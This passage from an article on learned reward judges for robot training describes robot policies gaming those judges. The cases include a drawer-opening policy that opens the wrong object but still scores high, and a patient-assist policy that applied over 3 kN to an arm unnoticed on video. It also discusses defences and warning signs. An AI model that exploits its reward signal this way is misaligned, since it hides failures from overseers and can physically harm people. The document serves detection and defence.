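| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling and similar) | 0.26 |

A low correlation could come from errors in the benchmark or in the raters' judgments. According to the paper, speed and contact force are hard to judge from video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. Someone watching the recording might not notice. The human evaluation was also small, and the two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83).

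### Why the two kinds of error do different harm

Before the current reward models, researchers had found that credit for partly correct behaviour could stop an agent from learning. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross rooms full of hazards. Their basic agent, rewarded for reaching the goal and for seeing anything new, learned to reach the goal in every training run. They then added rewards for following written instructions.

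When a program gave this extra reward only for following an instruction completely and in order, the agent still always learned. When the program also gave half the reward for a partial match, the agent reached the goal in 73% of training runs. When it also ignored the order of the instructions, the agent reached the goal in only 17% of runs, the same as with a learned judge. In one room, the last instruction was to walk to the door on the left, so the agent kept going there without the key that opens it.

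Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two errors using one artificial judge that gave false positives and another that gave false negatives. The false positives lowered the agent's final score more. This makes sense because a false positive gives the agent a reason to repeat the wrong behavior, whereas after a false negative it will keep exploring.

In both papers, though, the agent also got a correct reward when it reached the goal. A household robot may have no reward except the judge's. If the judge always rejects a particular way of doing the task, the robot gets no reward for learning it.

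Suppose the family that always sits by the window has a judge that learned from their photographs to reject the other five pairs of seats. A robot trained on its verdicts would set only the window seats. Its measured success rate would be perfect, and the family would see nothing wrong. If someone then left a sewing machine at one of those places, three seats would still be free, but the robot would have practised with only one of them. The Montezuma agent lost an option in a similar way. Its written instructions were to climb down a ladder, while the agent without them had found that it could jump off a ledge instead. Huang and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that ruling out acceptable routes in this way can also slow learning.

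Even a judge that accepts everything it should can narrow a robot's behaviour if it gives graded scores. Suppose two good tables start out equally common, and the judge scores one 0.9 and the other 0.8 because of a difference nobody at home would care about. By the formula above, with β = 0.05, the first becomes e², or about 7.4, times as common as the second. If the judge had simply marked both "done", they would have stayed equally common. This is a good reason to reward the verdict rather than the score when an instruction has many acceptable results.

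### Defences and what they cost

**Checking before training.** Luo and colleagues run the initial policy between 120 and 512 times, label each run by outcome and have the judge score them all. They expect training to make wrong-object runs more common if those runs score higher on average than the runs they could replace. Their predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check requires labelling far fewer runs than the 5,040 attempts of one training run. But it covers only failures that somebody thought to label and that the initial policy already makes. For example, if the robot has never used the rubbish chute, the check can't show that it might learn to throw a phone down it.

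**Harder negative examples.** One could train the judge on runs in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend this but haven't tested it. Tian and colleagues instead put examples of failure into the prompt of a judge based on GPT-5. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved the judge's rankings by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment low scores improved them by about 10% on pouring and tool use. They measured only agreement with people's rankings, so we don't know whether a robot trained with the improved judge would behave better. Collecting failures takes robot time and sometimes breaks things.

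**A stricter threshold.** Suppose a higher threshold halves the judge's recall to 45% but cuts its false-positive rate to 1%. For the earlier policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the share of deserved rewards rises from 50% to 83%, while the number of rewards per 1,000 runs drops from 180 to 54. The rewards are more reliable, but the robot gets fewer of them when it already had few. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested a cautious reward of this type, which is yes-or-no and includes a correction for noisy signals. They report significantly faster learning in several game-like environments.

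A threshold only helps if mistakes score lower than successes. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer runs, wrong-object failures exceeded that threshold 89% of the time and successes only 73%. Raising the threshold could easily have made matters worse. Gentler training doesn't solve the problem either, since it only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures as the policy moved away from its starting point.

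**Updating the judge.** *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how HIL-SERL, a method for training real robots, fits a success classifier and then adds examples to correct its errors. Wan and colleagues report that HIL-SERL reached nearly perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours, but people also took over the controls during training, so the classifier can't be the only reason for that success. AGILE updated its judge without human labels, but had to discard the highest-scoring states to avoid teaching the judge that successes were failures. Updating has to continue throughout training because each new policy produces different runs, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs may no longer have the same error rate.

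**Adding written conditions.** For the drawers, Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward if the robot moved anything the instruction didn't name. This failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. They succeeded by copying the simulator's final scene, putting the unnamed objects back where they had started, redrawing the pictures and having Robometer score those. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-cube stacks. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had a wrong-object failure in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for plain Robometer.

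This is the best tested of these fixes, and it needs a simulator but no labels. It would also hide side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the drawer, the redrawn picture shows the vase standing, so the builder would need a separate penalty for damage. It is also hard to see how to apply the method to "tidy the room", which doesn't name the objects to be moved.

**Adding a second judge to the reward.** Luo and colleagues also multiplied Robometer's score by that of a small classifier trained on 384 labelled runs. From the second initial policy, success rose by about 15 points, compared with 8 without the classifier, and the 16 highest-scoring runs were all successes. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person would have to label runs on a real robot. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) adds a second model that can reject the reward model's choices. In 60 choices among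 real robot runs, the share of chosen runs that completed the task without collisions or unnecessary recoveries rose from 58% to 70%, a difference of seven runs. The test did not involve training on the chosen runs.

**Keeping a judge out of training.** Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last policies with the judge used in training and again with a panel of judges that training never used. They then calculate

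panel's gain ÷ training judge's gain

If the training judge's acceptance rate rises from 20% to 70% and the panel's from 20% to 40%, the ratio is 0.4, so the panel confirms less than half of the improvement. This check can fail when judges share a mistake. RoboReward gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average of 0.95 out of 1 in the drawer task, so using it to check a policy trained on Robometer would probably have revealed nothing. At least part of the panel should therefore be human. People cost more, but they only have to label a sample from the first and last policies. Their labels must stay out of training to remain an independent check.

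### Signs of exploitation

A builder who keeps recordings from several points in training can look for the following.

- The judge's scores keep rising after people's verdicts on a random sample have levelled off.
- The judge wrongly accepts a larger share of failures from the latest policy than from the first one. The same people should label both sets, without knowing which is which.
- One kind of failure becomes more common, even if success is rising too. This takes more labels than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25%, a builder needs about 200 labelled runs from each policy.
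- The highest-scoring runs are wrong. Watching the top 16 takes a few minutes, and in the drawer study it would have exposed the problem immediately.
- The score hardly changes when the instruction names a different object. When Luo and colleagues asked for the upper drawer instead, Robometer still preferred runs that had opened the middle one.
- The robot's successes become more alike. If it used to set all six pairs of seats and now sets one, the judge may be rejecting the others.
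- Measurements that the judge doesn't receive, such as contact force, speed or the number of objects moved, drift away from those in human demonstrations. A force sensor would have caught the robot that pressed on the patient's arm.
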